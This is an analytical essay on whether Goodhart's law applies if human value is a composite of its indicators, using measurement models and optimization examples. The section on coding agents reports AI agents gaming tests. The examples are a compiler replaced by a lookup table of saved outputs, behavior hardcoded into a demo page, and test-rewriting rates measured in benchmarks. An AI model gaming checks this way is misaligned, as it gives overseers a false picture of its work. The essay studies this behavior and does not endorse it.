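# Does Goodhart's Law Still Apply If Human Value Is Made Up of Its Indicators?

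## Two ways an indicator can relate to value, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize the measure. A school that pays teachers for test scores gets higher scores, but not always more learning. The usual explanation assumes that the measure and the goal are separate and can diverge. But some quantities consist entirely of their indicators. A country's population change over a year is births minus deaths plus net migration, so anyone who gets those figures right also gets the population change right. Suppose human value works the same way, and a good life is just health, friendship and whatever else belongs on the list. Could an optimizer (a person, institution or machine that pushes the indicators as high as they will go) then still miss any of that value?

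### Two equations

Measurement theory deals with quantities that nobody observes directly, such as intelligence, stress or social standing. Researchers measure these quantities through indicators, which are observable things that are signs or parts of the quantity.

In a reflective model the quantity causes its indicators. Write V for the quantity and x₁, x₂ and so on for the indicators. Each indicator has an equation of its own:

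indicator = loading × quantity + error, or xᵢ = λᵢV + eᵢ

The loading λᵢ is the amount by which the indicator moves, on average, when the quantity rises by one unit. The error eᵢ is the combined effect of everything else that moves that indicator. In an alcohol thermometer, for example, warmth expands the alcohol, and the height of the column indicates the temperature. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) adds a constant to each equation. This can be useful for a Fahrenheit thermometer, which has a loading of 1.8 on Celsius temperature and a constant of 32. Four thermometers in the same room have four equations, each with its own error, but the temperature is the same in all of them.

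In a formative model the arrow points the other way, and a single equation covers all the indicators:

quantity = sum of (weight × indicator) + disturbance, or V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + d

An indicator's weight is how much one unit of it adds to the quantity. The disturbance term d is the part of the quantity that the listed indicators do not account for. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which sociologists assemble from income, education and occupational prestige. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) point out in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a raise in salary changes a person's status, and not the other way around. When d is zero, the indicators and the rule for combining them fully determine the quantity, and the quantity is a composite.

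The same quantity can have some indicators that are its causes and others that are its effects. Bollen and Bauldry used the answers that 483 American adults gave to five health questions in the 1991 General Social Survey, a large national survey. Some of the questions asked about illnesses serious enough to need a doctor, and about hospital stays or disability, in the past year and in the four years before it. Events like these plausibly change how healthy people think they are, so Bollen and Bauldry modeled them as causes of perceived health. The other questions asked people to rate their health and their satisfaction with it, and those ratings are plausibly effects of perceived health. Bollen and Bauldry suspect that most researchers would have started by treating all five answers as effects.

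### What the direction changes in practice

Reflective indicators share a cause, so they should be correlated. If their errors are independent, the covariance of two indicators equals the product of their loadings times the variance of the quantity. On standardized scales, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Among cases with the same value of the quantity, the correlation disappears because only the errors vary. The formative equation does not predict that indicators will be correlated. Someone who spends long hours with coworkers may spend fewer with friends, but both count towards her social interaction.

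To find the direction, researchers have to think about whether a change in the thing measured would change its indicators or the reverse, because correlations among the indicators don't settle it. Edwards (2011) warns against inferring the direction from correlations in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, even though he wants researchers to give up formative models. Weak correlations may only mean that somebody wrote poor reflective questions, and formative indicators can correlate strongly by accident. Bollen and Bauldry know of no statistical test that settles the matter either. Using data on self-control from 30 countries, Brauer, Day and Graham (2026) could rule out a single reflective trait in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, but could not tell a formative quantity from a mere label for things that happen to correlate.

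The two kinds of indicator differ in what happens when one is dropped. The average of four equally noisy thermometers has half the typical error of one thermometer. With three thermometers, the error rises to about 0.58 of a single thermometer's, but the average still measures the room's temperature. In contrast, dropping time with friends from a measure of social interaction that also counts time with family, strangers and coworkers changes what is being measured. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) describes how researchers gradually make this kind of change to their own measures. They start with a broad formative set, delete the indicators with weak statistical relationships, and publish the correlated ones that remain as a reliable scale under the old name. The scale may pass every reliability check while covering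 a much narrower subject.

For Goodhart's law, the most important difference between the two kinds of indicator is what happens to the quantity when somebody changes the indicator. Warming a thermometer's bulb with your fingers raises the reading but doesn't warm the room, because the reading has no effect on the room's temperature. In the formative model, by contrast, giving a clerk a raise increases the clerk's socioeconomic status by the raise times the weight on income. Bollen and Bauldry recommend classifying an indicator by imagining a change in it and asking whether the quantity would change too, then imagining a change in the quantity and asking whether the indicator would change.

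### Indicators that cause a quantity and indicators that define it

The word "formative" covers two relations that behave differently under optimization. Hours since the last meal are an indicator of hunger because going without food makes people hungry. Lost sleep is an indicator of fatigue in the same way. But hunger is a state of the body that other things also affect. Hard exercise can bring it on early, and nausea can remove it altogether. The disturbance term represents these other influences. A person can therefore go ten hours without eating and, without contradiction, not be hungry.

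Births, deaths and migration make up population change rather than causing it in this sense. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a paper in the philosophy of measurement, treats the relation as an accounting identity, true by definition, and puts the labor force (the employed plus the unemployed) in the same group. There is no disturbance term because the components account for the whole change. If births exceeded deaths and nobody moved, a calculation that showed no population growth would contain an arithmetic error.

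Statisticians make nearly the same distinction. Bollen and Bauldry say that an indicator that causes the quantity has a real effect on it, and that the size of this effect should stay the same whichever consequence of the quantity a researcher studies. The weights in a composite, by contrast, may be set by convention, and a researcher may choose different ones for different purposes. Kruasom sorts cases by asking whether the quantity exists independently of the set of indicators and the weighting rule, as hunger does and population change does not.

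Socioeconomic status falls somewhere between them. Bollen and Bauldry define it as a person's overall standing in a society's system of ranks, so income and education are causes of it. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* takes the relation to be one of constitution or definition. These seem to be two different quantities with the same name. Status also lacks the common unit that population change has. Births, deaths and migrants are all counted in people, but dollars, years of schooling and prestige can't be added together until somebody picks weights, and methodologists dispute whether any choice of weights is better than arbitrary.

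Raising the indicators is the same thing as raising the quantity only if the relation between them is definitional. If health were related to value the way hours without food are related to hunger, better health would usually make a life better, but something in the disturbance term could cancel the gain. If health were instead related to value the way births are related to population change, a gain in health, with everything else on the list unchanged, would have to be a gain in value.

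The definitional relation raises the question of who has the authority to say what value consists of. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat": an analyst or some other authority decrees which criteria make up the thing, as happens with professional accreditation. An accrediting body does have authority over what accreditation consists of, but it is much less clear that anyone has that authority over human value. A defender of the definitional reading will therefore probably want to hold that people discover what belongs on the list rather than decree it.

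### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in his writing on monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it the next year. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

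In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) made the adage more exact and described four variants of it. The goal is what somebody wants, and the proxy is the measure they optimize in its place. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse. People can optimize by selection, picking cases whose proxy is already high, or by intervention, acting to change things.

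Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest proxy values also selects for error. The chosen cases still tend to do better than average on the goal, but by less than their proxy values suggest. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the world into a region where the previously observed relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a gale beyond its design limits, and a rule that links its readings to storm damage then fails in the worst storms.

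Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy but the goal does not change, because the proxy does not cause the goal. For example, a teacher who raises the grades in the register does not help students learn more. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents with their own goals respond to the proxy in ways that break its link to the original goal. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

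Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, whereas causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Someone who picks the rooms with the highest thermometer readings will mostly end up in warm rooms, but heating the thermometers will not make the rooms warm. In a related result for machine learning, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a system that learns without accounting for causal structure can make the proxy and the goal diverge. In one of the structures they study, a hidden third factor influences both.

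The four-way division is still used, for example in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), but it has been criticized. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional category does not resemble what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional effect is unavoidable wherever a metric is inexact, and if that were enough for Goodhart's law to apply, the law would apply to nearly every measurement ever made. It is more useful to know how much of the goal the optimizer loses.

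Majka and El-Mhamdi have worked this out for selection. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the goal among the selected cases as the proxy threshold for selection rises. Suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 3 and 1. At high thresholds, the selected cases' average goal value is about three quarters of the threshold. The correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, but the average goal value keeps rising. They call this the benign form.

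The outcome is worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so that extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal. A very high proxy value is then mostly error. Earlier work assumed that goal and discrepancy were independent and found a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which the expected value of the goal stays below its maximum however strongly one selects on the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and built a case in which large errors occur together with small values of the goal. In that case, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises, which is the strong form. All of these results start from a discrepancy between proxy and goal. The formative reading, which treats value as a composite of its indicators, is attractive because the discrepancy is zero if the optimizer has the right components and weights and observes the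 components exactly.

### Two readings of human value

On the reflective reading, human value is a hidden state that causes a person's choices and ratings. Engineers who train language models on human feedback already make this kind of assumption. They show someone two answers to a question, record which one she prefers, and assume that her preference depends on rewards she assigns to the answers internally, which nobody else can observe. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) presents this as the standard assumption. To get from rewards to choices, engineers usually use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of choosing one answer over the other is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, a difference of 1 about 73 percent, and a difference of 3 about 95 percent. This function is a curve,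 whereas the reflective equation is a straight line, but in both the hidden quantity causes the observed behavior. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the hidden preferences change as a person interacts with an AI system, and still infers them from what she does or says.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons yields a score that depends on how the engineers sampled the comparisons and on the model and loss function they fitted, not a neutral human preference. Because the score changes with the rule for combining its inputs, it looks more like a composite than a measurement like temperature.

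In the definitional version of the formative reading, value is a whole made up of goods. Philosophers of well-being call theories of roughly this shape objective-list theories. Health research has a smaller-scale counterpart. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, a paper on causal diagrams, uses as examples the PHQ-9, a one-dimensional depression questionnaire, and the EQ-5D, a multidimensional health questionnaire. It is natural to think that depression causes the low mood and poor sleep that patients report on the PHQ-9. The EQ-5D covers walking, washing and dressing, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety. It is harder to believe that a single hidden state produces all of these, and it seems more natural to count being able to walk and being free of pain as parts of good health.

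The readings also differ on what an observer could be mistaken about. Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a reflective model must assume a real quantity behind the indicators, because a researcher can misjudge a person's position on a scale only if the person has a true position. A formative model does not require this assumption, and they note that nothing in the way socioeconomic status is constructed shows that it exists apart from the measurements. Applied to value, this means that on the hidden-state reading, an observer could know every choice a person ever made and every rating she ever gave and still be mistaken about how good her life is. On the composite reading, an observer who knew the state of each component, the weights and the rule for combining them would have nothing more to learn about how good her life is.

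As an example of the composite reading, suppose the value of a life consists only of health and friendship. These components are the condition of the person's body and the friendships she actually has. A score on a health survey records her health but is not part of the value of her life. Suppose also that each component is on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the rule of combination is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.6 on health and 0.4 on friendship. With health at 5 and friendship at 8, the value of the life is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. One more unit of health raises it to 6.8. The weights also fix a trade-off rate, which is the amount of one component that makes up for the loss of one unit of the other. In this example, 1.5 units of friendship make up for the loss of one unit of health.

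On the hidden-state reading of the same life, the indicators would be things like the score out of ten she gives her life in an interview, or her refusal of a well-paid job in a city where she knows nobody. Her value would be the hidden state behind both, and a flattering interviewer could raise the score without changing her value.

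## Value as the hidden cause of its indicators

If value is a hidden state that causes its indicators, an optimizer can raise any indicator without raising value, as the interviewer does by using flattery to raise the score out of ten. The damage depends on whether the optimizer looks for lives that already score high or acts to raise the scores.

### Finding a high score and making one

In a reflective model with one indicator and a loading of 1, x = V + e, where x is the score, V is value and e is error. Suppose value and error are independent across a population, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An average person then has a value and a score of 0.

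Among people whose score is 3, the averages of V and e must add up to 3. V and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each averages 1.5. An optimizer that selects these people gets an expected value well above the population's, but on average half of their score is error. This is regressional Goodhart, and it is fairly mild here. People with a score of 4 have an expected value of 2, so picking the highest scores still gives the highest expected value.

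Suppose instead that the optimizer picks people at random and sets each person's score to 3 by acting on the score alone, perhaps by coaching them on what to answer. In the model, this replaces the equation x = V + e with x = 3. It doesn't change V, so the expected value is still 0, and it would still be 0 if the optimizer set every score to 30. Statisticians write the two results as E[V | x = 3] = 1.5 and E[V | do(x = 3)] = 0, where "do" marks an action rather than an observation.

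A coach could also add 3 points to everybody's score. The ranking of people would not change, and the correlation between score and value would stay at about 0.71, so an analyst who checked only the correlation would miss the change. But people who now score 3 used to score 0, and their expected value is still 0.

Garrabrant's original post on the four variants, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates the causal failure with a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and starts practicing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a positive correlation between proxy and outcome in past data does not show that the policy with the best expected proxy also has the best expected outcome. Designers therefore have to check a proxy under the interventions it will guide.

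Selecting for high proxy scores works less well when the errors have heavy tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the proxy and the goal even become negatively correlated among the top scores if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

### Averaging several indicators

The usual remedy for a noisy indicator is to collect more indicators. With k indicators of the same kind and independent errors, the average score equals V plus the average error, which has variance 1/k. Value's share of the total variance is then 1/(1 + 1/k) = k/(k + 1). Among people with a given average score, the mean of V is that fraction of the score.

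| Indicators averaged | Expected value if the optimizer finds an average score of 3 | Expected value if the optimizer sets the average score to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.70 | 0 |
| 99 | 2.97 | 0 |

Averaging removes error, but error wasn't the problem in the right-hand column, so that column doesn't improve. A coach who can get people to 3 on one question can get them to 3 on all nine, or can raise the average by 3 by adding 27 points to a single answer. An answer that far out of line is easy to spot, and a median would ignore it. Adding indicators can therefore make manipulation more laborious or more visible, which matters, but it doesn't give the indicators any influence over value.

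The estimates in the middle column are also optimistic for human beings. When one person answers nine questions in one sitting, her mood that day and her wish to please the interviewer can affect all her answers. If half of each error's variance is common to all the questions, value's share becomes 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5/k), which never exceeds two thirds. Even if a hundred questions had an average score of 3, the expected value would then be only about 2. A manipulator could also shift every answer at once by influencing the common part of the error.

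### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant list three kinds of intervention under causal Goodhart, and the kinds differ in where the optimizer acts. Coaching someone's answers is one of them.

In metric manipulation, the optimizer sets the metric directly and changes nothing else, like the teacher who raises grades in the register. If the teacher raises only some of the grades, the register becomes a less reliable guide to learning but is still useful to some degree.

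An intermediary intervention happens further back in the chain. Learning affects what students write in the exam, and what they write affects the grade. If a teacher leaks the questions, the answers no longer depend on what the students learned. The grades still match the answers, so an audit of the register would find nothing. The corresponding chain for value might run from how someone's life is going, through her opinion of how it is going, to the score she reports. If a persuasive speaker changes her opinion, she will report the new one sincerely, and a check for dishonest answers would not catch the problem.

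The third possibility is that the optimizer acts on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. Suppose regular sleep improves people's lives and, separately, makes them answer questionnaires more generously. Let X be sleep, value be X plus one influence, and the score be X plus another, where X and the two influences are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Value and score then have a correlation of 0.5. If a program fixes everyone's sleep at X = 2, average value and average score both rise to 2, but the correlation drops to zero because only the two independent influences still vary.

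This shared-cause case is much less bad than the other two because value did go up, but the optimizer can no longer use the score as a guide to the next step. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the overall outcome need not be worse than with no optimization. In their example, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, and students' scores on two different tests then agree less than they used to. They also point out that this can happen without ignorance. Someone may use an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, and still invalidate it by building so many that they slow the wind.

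### When raising value is the cheaper route

So far the optimizer has acted on the indicator alone, but under a reflective model it can also raise the score by raising the value itself. With a loading of 1, raising someone's value by 3 raises her expected score by 3. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of students with strong reasons to do well in an exam, who can raise their scores by studying or by cheating. Cheating is possible under a reflective model, but whether students cheat depends on the effort and risk each option involves.

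Suppose an optimizer that maximizes only a survey score has eight hours to spend on each person. Raising the score by one point takes four hours if the optimizer improves the person's life and one hour if it coaches her on the survey. Eight hours of coaching raise the score by eight points, while eight hours of improving her life raise it by two, so the optimizer coaches her and her value does not change. Now suppose the survey's designers rewrite the questions so that coaching takes five hours a point, leaving the causal direction between value and score the same. Eight hours of coaching now yield only 1.6 points, so the optimizer improves her life instead, and her value rises by 2.

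Each further point usually takes longer to gain as the easy gains run out, so an optimizer will use both routes. Suppose a gain of a points through value takes 2a² hours and a gain of b points through coaching takes b²/2 hours. The optimizer raises the score most in a given time when the next bit of score takes equally long by either route, which happens when b is four times a. Ten hours then yield one point through value and four through coaching, and forty hours yield two and eight. Coaching always accounts for four fifths of the increase in score, but value still rises as the optimizer spends more hours.

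The worst pattern arises when manipulation takes a long time to discover but little time to repeat, because a stronger optimizer can then do less good than a weaker one with the same indicator and the same person. Suppose it takes ten hours to work out which answers score well and half an hour per point after that, while improving someone's life takes four hours per point. With eight hours, the optimizer doesn't have time to find the trick, so it improves her life and raises her value by 2. With twelve hours, it could gain three points by improving her life or four by using the trick, so it uses the trick and her value doesn't rise.

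Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early measurement of such a rise and fall in language models trained against a learned reward model, though they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. The fall is not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with proxies of varying quality in small simulated decision problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and optimized the proxies increasingly hard. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That percentage depends on which environments and proxies they sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often the problem arises elsewhere, but the results show that a faulty proxy can often be optimized heavily without the true reward falling.

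### Coding agents and their tests

Software is a good way to study the reflective case because working code passes its tests, but passing them does not make code work. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise programs on their own, often try to pass a set of tests, and researchers can then check the program in other ways.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that covered the required features one at a time. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features as a real user would. The hidden tests required nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passed both sets, so a program that met the specification should have scored equally well on both.

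The agents, which included OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, scored close to full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was between about 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on the method used to choose which version of a program to develop further. Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the results varied widely.

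In one run, Codex was asked to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it took a shortcut. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each test program to its saved output. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept whichever version had the best visible score, so it kept the table.

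The compiler run also complicates the idea that selection is safe from causal Goodhart. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal failure. He said it cannot arise when choosing among algorithms by their test scores, because choosing an algorithm does not change how well it performs. The search method in the compiler run also only chose among programs, but those programs were written by an agent that could run the tests and write code to fit them. Selection therefore avoids causal Goodhart only if nobody has already intervened on the indicator in the options being compared.

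Deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database program built this way passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count every gap between the two scores as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure. That seems too broad, since an honest program with bugs can also have a gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking. The gap shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, but it doesn't show what caused the overstatement.

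The most direct evidence of why this happens comes from *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026). The researchers asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, which is code that other programmers can call from their own programs. In twelve runs, the agents could run 222 tests as they worked but could not see how the tests were written. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of the eleven, some of the requested library was missing or unused because the agent had written the tested behavior straight into the demonstration page on which the tests ran. In six further runs without access to the tests, the agents scored only 148 to 189 but built real, if unfinished, libraries.

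Ma and colleagues then carried out Bollen and Bauldry's thought experiment by disabling parts of the libraries to see whether the scores would change. In one run, they replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that does nothing, and the program still passed all 29 resizing tests. In another run that had also passed all 29, the same change made 12 tests fail. The library was a cause of the perfect score only in the second program, and no one could have learned this from the scores alone.

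Later work has found similar gaps. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 of 644 code repairs that passed the functional tests (34.3 percent) broke other constraints they were supposed to respect. Tests that agents write for themselves are even weaker indicators. *FeatureArc* (2026) reports that when agents finished a stage of work with their own tests passing, the code passed hidden tests 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent for all stages. This difference is so small that the agents' own tests are nearly useless even for selection.

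How hard it is to pass honestly or by cheating also matters. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, which agents were told to follow, so any pass had to be a cheat. When the researchers altered a single expected result in each task, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76 percent of a set of realistic repair tasks and 2.9 percent of a set of short programming puzzles. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat lowered performance on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from rewriting them, but other tricks still worked. On a version of the repair tasks with openly contradictory tests, letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 percent to 9 percent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

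To protect indicators of human value, an evaluator could withhold some survey questions, just as software evaluators keep some tests hidden. This would expose coaching on particular answers, but not an optimizer that had influenced people's mood or their readiness to please, because answers to the withheld questions are symptoms too and their scores would rise with the rest. A software user can eventually try the program on the job she needs done. There is no equivalent check on the hidden-state reading of value, because people can observe only more indicators.

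## Value as made up of its indicators: the argument that nothing is missed

On the composite reading, there is no hidden state behind health and friendship for an optimizer to miss. This suggests an argument that would make Goodhart's law irrelevant to human value, which can be called the dissolving argument. It has three premises:

1. Every component of value is on the optimizer's list.
2. The optimizer acts on the components themselves and not on records of them.
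3. The optimizer's weights and rule of combination are right.

Let s be a complete description of a state of the world, P(s) the number that the optimizer maximizes, and V(s) the value of that state. If all three premises are true, then P(s) = V(s) for every s. The proxy and the goal are then the same function, so there can be no Goodhart effect, which requires two quantities whose relationship can break down.

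None of the four variants can then arise. Regressional Goodhart requires an error that selection can favor, but P − V is always zero. Extremal Goodhart requires a region where proxy and goal differ, but they are equal even in unobserved states. This makes the third premise demanding, because weights that are right only for ordinary lives do not satisfy it. Causal Goodhart requires an action that changes P without changing V, but they are the same number. Adversarial Goodhart requires people who can gain by raising the proxy while harming the goal, as the cobra breeders did. Other people can still do harm, for instance by making someone ill, but this lowers P and V together.

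Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes three kinds of proxy, each of which roughly corresponds to the failure of one premise. A proxy that covers only some of the features that matter violates the first premise. One that uses different features because they correlate with the ones that matter violates the second. One that combines the right features too simply, for example by adding them unweighted because nobody knows the weights, violates the third.

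One of Edwards's criticisms of formative models supports the dissolving argument. Edwards objects that indicators cannot cause a quantity if they are parts of it, because a cause and its effect must be distinct. By the same reasoning, if health is part of value, no causal chain runs from one to the other, so an intervention has none to bypass.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will succeed. The optimizer may choose a drug that it wrongly expects to work, and value then doesn't rise because health doesn't. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum post by Mateusz, would probably count this as a Goodhart failure. The post defines such a failure as a change in the target that falls short of expectations and shows that a different action would have been better, and it traces all such failures to mistaken beliefs about causes. That definition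 seems too broad, since it includes ordinary mistakes by people aiming at exactly what they want. The dissolving argument concerns only losses from a gap between proxy and goal.

### Raising one component and raising the whole

In the running example, one more unit of health adds 0.6 to the value of a life if friendship stays the same. But friendship may not stay the same, because someone who trains every evening sees less of her friends. In general:

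change in value = 0.6 × change in health + 0.4 × change in friendship

| Plan | Change in health | Change in friendship | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise at home before work | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Train alone every evening | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Spend a year at a remote clinic | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Join a walking club | +0.5 | +1 | +0.7 |

The first three plans do equally well on health, but the year at the clinic makes her life worse. Gaining a unit of health raises the value of her life only if she loses less than 1.5 units of friendship in the process.

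An optimizer that maximizes the whole composite doesn't need this proviso. It subtracts as much for lost friendship as the loss takes from the value of her life, so it rejects the clinic and picks the walking club, even though the club does the least for her health. The claim that "optimizing the components of value is optimizing value" is therefore ambiguous. It is true of an optimizer that maximizes the components together, using the right rule, but false of one that raises each component without subtracting the losses this causes in the others.

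### When the proxy is one of several causes

Part of the argument still holds if the proxy is only one of several causes of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case an ignored additional cause. In their simple model, the goal is normally distributed around X + Metric, where X is the cause the optimizer ignores. Their example is height above the ground, which is one of several things that affect wind speed. They say that selecting on such a metric can worsen regressional Goodhart or produce extremal Goodhart, but cannot produce causal Goodhart.

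Without the remaining noise, the goal is G = M + X. Suppose the metric M and the other cause X are independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. People whose metric is 3 have an expected goal value of 3. If an optimizer picks people at random and sets their metric to 3, their expected goal value is also 3. In the reflective model, the expected goal value was 1.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. Selecting people with a high metric and setting people's metric high now give the same expected goal value, because the metric affects the goal.

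This assumes that the optimizer can change M without affecting X. If gains in M come at the expense of X, the goal may fall because the proxy leaves X out, even though M still affects the goal.

The metric is still an imperfect guide for selection. Its correlation with the goal is about 0.71, and the person with the highest metric usually doesn't have the highest goal value, because somebody else has a larger X. However, the usual sign of regressional Goodhart is missing, since the selected people do as well on average as their metric predicts.

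A formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi gives the same result. They assume the goal and the discrepancy (proxy minus goal) follow correlated bell curves with variances a and b and covariance c. Among cases whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal value is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is the three quarters mentioned earlier. Here the discrepancy is −X, so a = 2, b = 1 and c = −1, and the fraction is exactly 1. The correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group still falls as the threshold rises, to about 0.1 at a threshold of 10, but the average goal value stays close to the threshold.

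It is hard to see anything here that should count as a Goodhart failure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes this point about regressional Goodhart in general. If the proxy was a decent but imperfect measure before, and is no worse at the top of the range, then it is still a good measure. The post suggests reserving the term for losses beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings. By that standard, a proxy has no Goodhart problem if it contributes causally to the goal and the goal's other causes are independent of it and combine with it additively.

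It matters that the indicators simply add together, as an example from Mateusz shows. Someone wants as many pieces of fruit in a basket as possible and can choose only the number of apples, from 0 to 100. She doesn't know how many bananas and oranges there will be, but she should choose 100 apples, because the unknown fruit adds the same amount whatever she does. If she wanted exactly 120 pieces, the right number of apples would depend on the number of bananas and oranges.

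Manheim and Garrabrant also warn of extremal Goodhart when X has a different distribution from the error the optimizer assumed, or when X has a nonlinear effect. Other agents can exploit the omission too. For example, a clinic paid for health gains might isolate its patients from their friends. The formative structure therefore removes causal Goodhart by itself, but removes the other three variants only when the premises hold.

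### Stipulating a composite and discovering one

An obvious objection is that the dissolving argument succeeds only by definition, and an index that is right by definition may not be anything people care about. Suppose a city council defines "flourishing" as 0.6 times residents' average health plus 0.4 times the number of park benches per thousand residents. No policy can raise this index without raising flourishing as the council defines it, because the definition makes the list complete and the weights right. But residents may reasonably ask why they should want so many benches.

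Edwards makes a related point about quantities that consist only of their indicators. The name of such a quantity is just a label for the indicators as a group, so a researcher can drop it and study the indicators directly. If the council's statisticians dropped "flourishing," they would still have their data on health and benches, but the benches would no longer sound important.

Someone who claims to have discovered what value consists of could be wrong. *Why Agent Foundations*, a forum post about the theoretical side of AI alignment, gives an example from electronics where this kind of discovery succeeds. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking information by radio, so they ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. The engineers should have required zero mutual information,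 which means that an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the internal signals from the leaked one.

A leaked signal can carry information about the internal signal even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, and anyone who receives a 0 knows the internal signal exactly.

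The post calls a formulation that holds up under this kind of pressure a "True Name," and concludes that Goodhart's law is not inevitable. Mutual information succeeds because it matches whether an eavesdropper can learn anything, a fact the engineers did not stipulate. If they had defined security as zero correlation, they would have met their target exactly and still leaked information. The post is more cautious about human values, referring to their True Name only "insofar as such a thing exists."

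It is also less clear how anyone would test a proposed True Name of value. The best evidence is probably people's considered judgments about particular lives. A woman might have perfect health and many friends, but a family that lies to her every day about everything else. If a composite of health and friendship ranks her life above nearly all others, many people will conclude that the composite leaves something out.

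The dissolving argument is valid whether the composite is stipulated or supposed to be a discovery. Stipulating the composite makes the premises certain, but the conclusion is then only about an index. If the composite is supposed to be a discovery, the conclusion is about human value, but any of the premises might be false. It is a mistake to stipulate the premises and then treat the conclusion as a certainty about human value.

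People who live with an index for long enough can also come to care about the index itself. According to Neth, the philosopher Nguyen calls this value capture. *Value capture*, a forum post on the idea, distinguishes it from the ordinary case of a writer who wants to write good posts and uses readers' votes as a convenient but flawed proxy. A captured writer wants the votes themselves. Because her proxy has become her goal, she will report no loss, but she has lost something by the values she started with. Agreement between an index and what people currently want is therefore weak evidence that the index measures what was worth wanting.

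### Whether there are true values to miss

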